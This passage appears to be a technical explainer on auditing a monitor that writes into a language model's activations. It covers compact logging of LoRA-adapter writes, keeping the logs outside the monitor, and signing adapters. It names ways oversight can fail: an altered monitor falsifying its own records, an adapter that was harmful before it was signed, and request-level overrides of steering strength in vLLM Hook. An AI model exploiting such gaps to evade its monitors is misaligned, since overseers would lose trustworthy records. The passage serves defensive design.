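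Logging lets an investigator reconstruct what a monitor wrote. Storing every write in full takes 131 megabytes for a single answer of 500 tokens, assuming 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates of two bytes each. For a LoRA adapter of rank 8, the log only needs the eight numbers in Ax for each write, because the investigator can multiply them by B to recover it. This takes 256 kilobytes with one adapted matrix per layer. Software outside the monitor should produce the log, since an altered monitor could falsify its own records. The log doesn't show what the answer would have been without the write. To estimate that, the investigator has to run the model again, and the answer may then differ because of rounding.

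A digital signature lets the server check that an adapter is the exact file someone approved, so nobody can replace it unnoticed after the tests. It doesn't help if the adapter was already harmful when the developer signed it. The signature also has to cover every setting that affects the write. In vLLM Hook, a request can override the strength of a steering vector, so a correctly signed vector could run at a strength nobody has tested.
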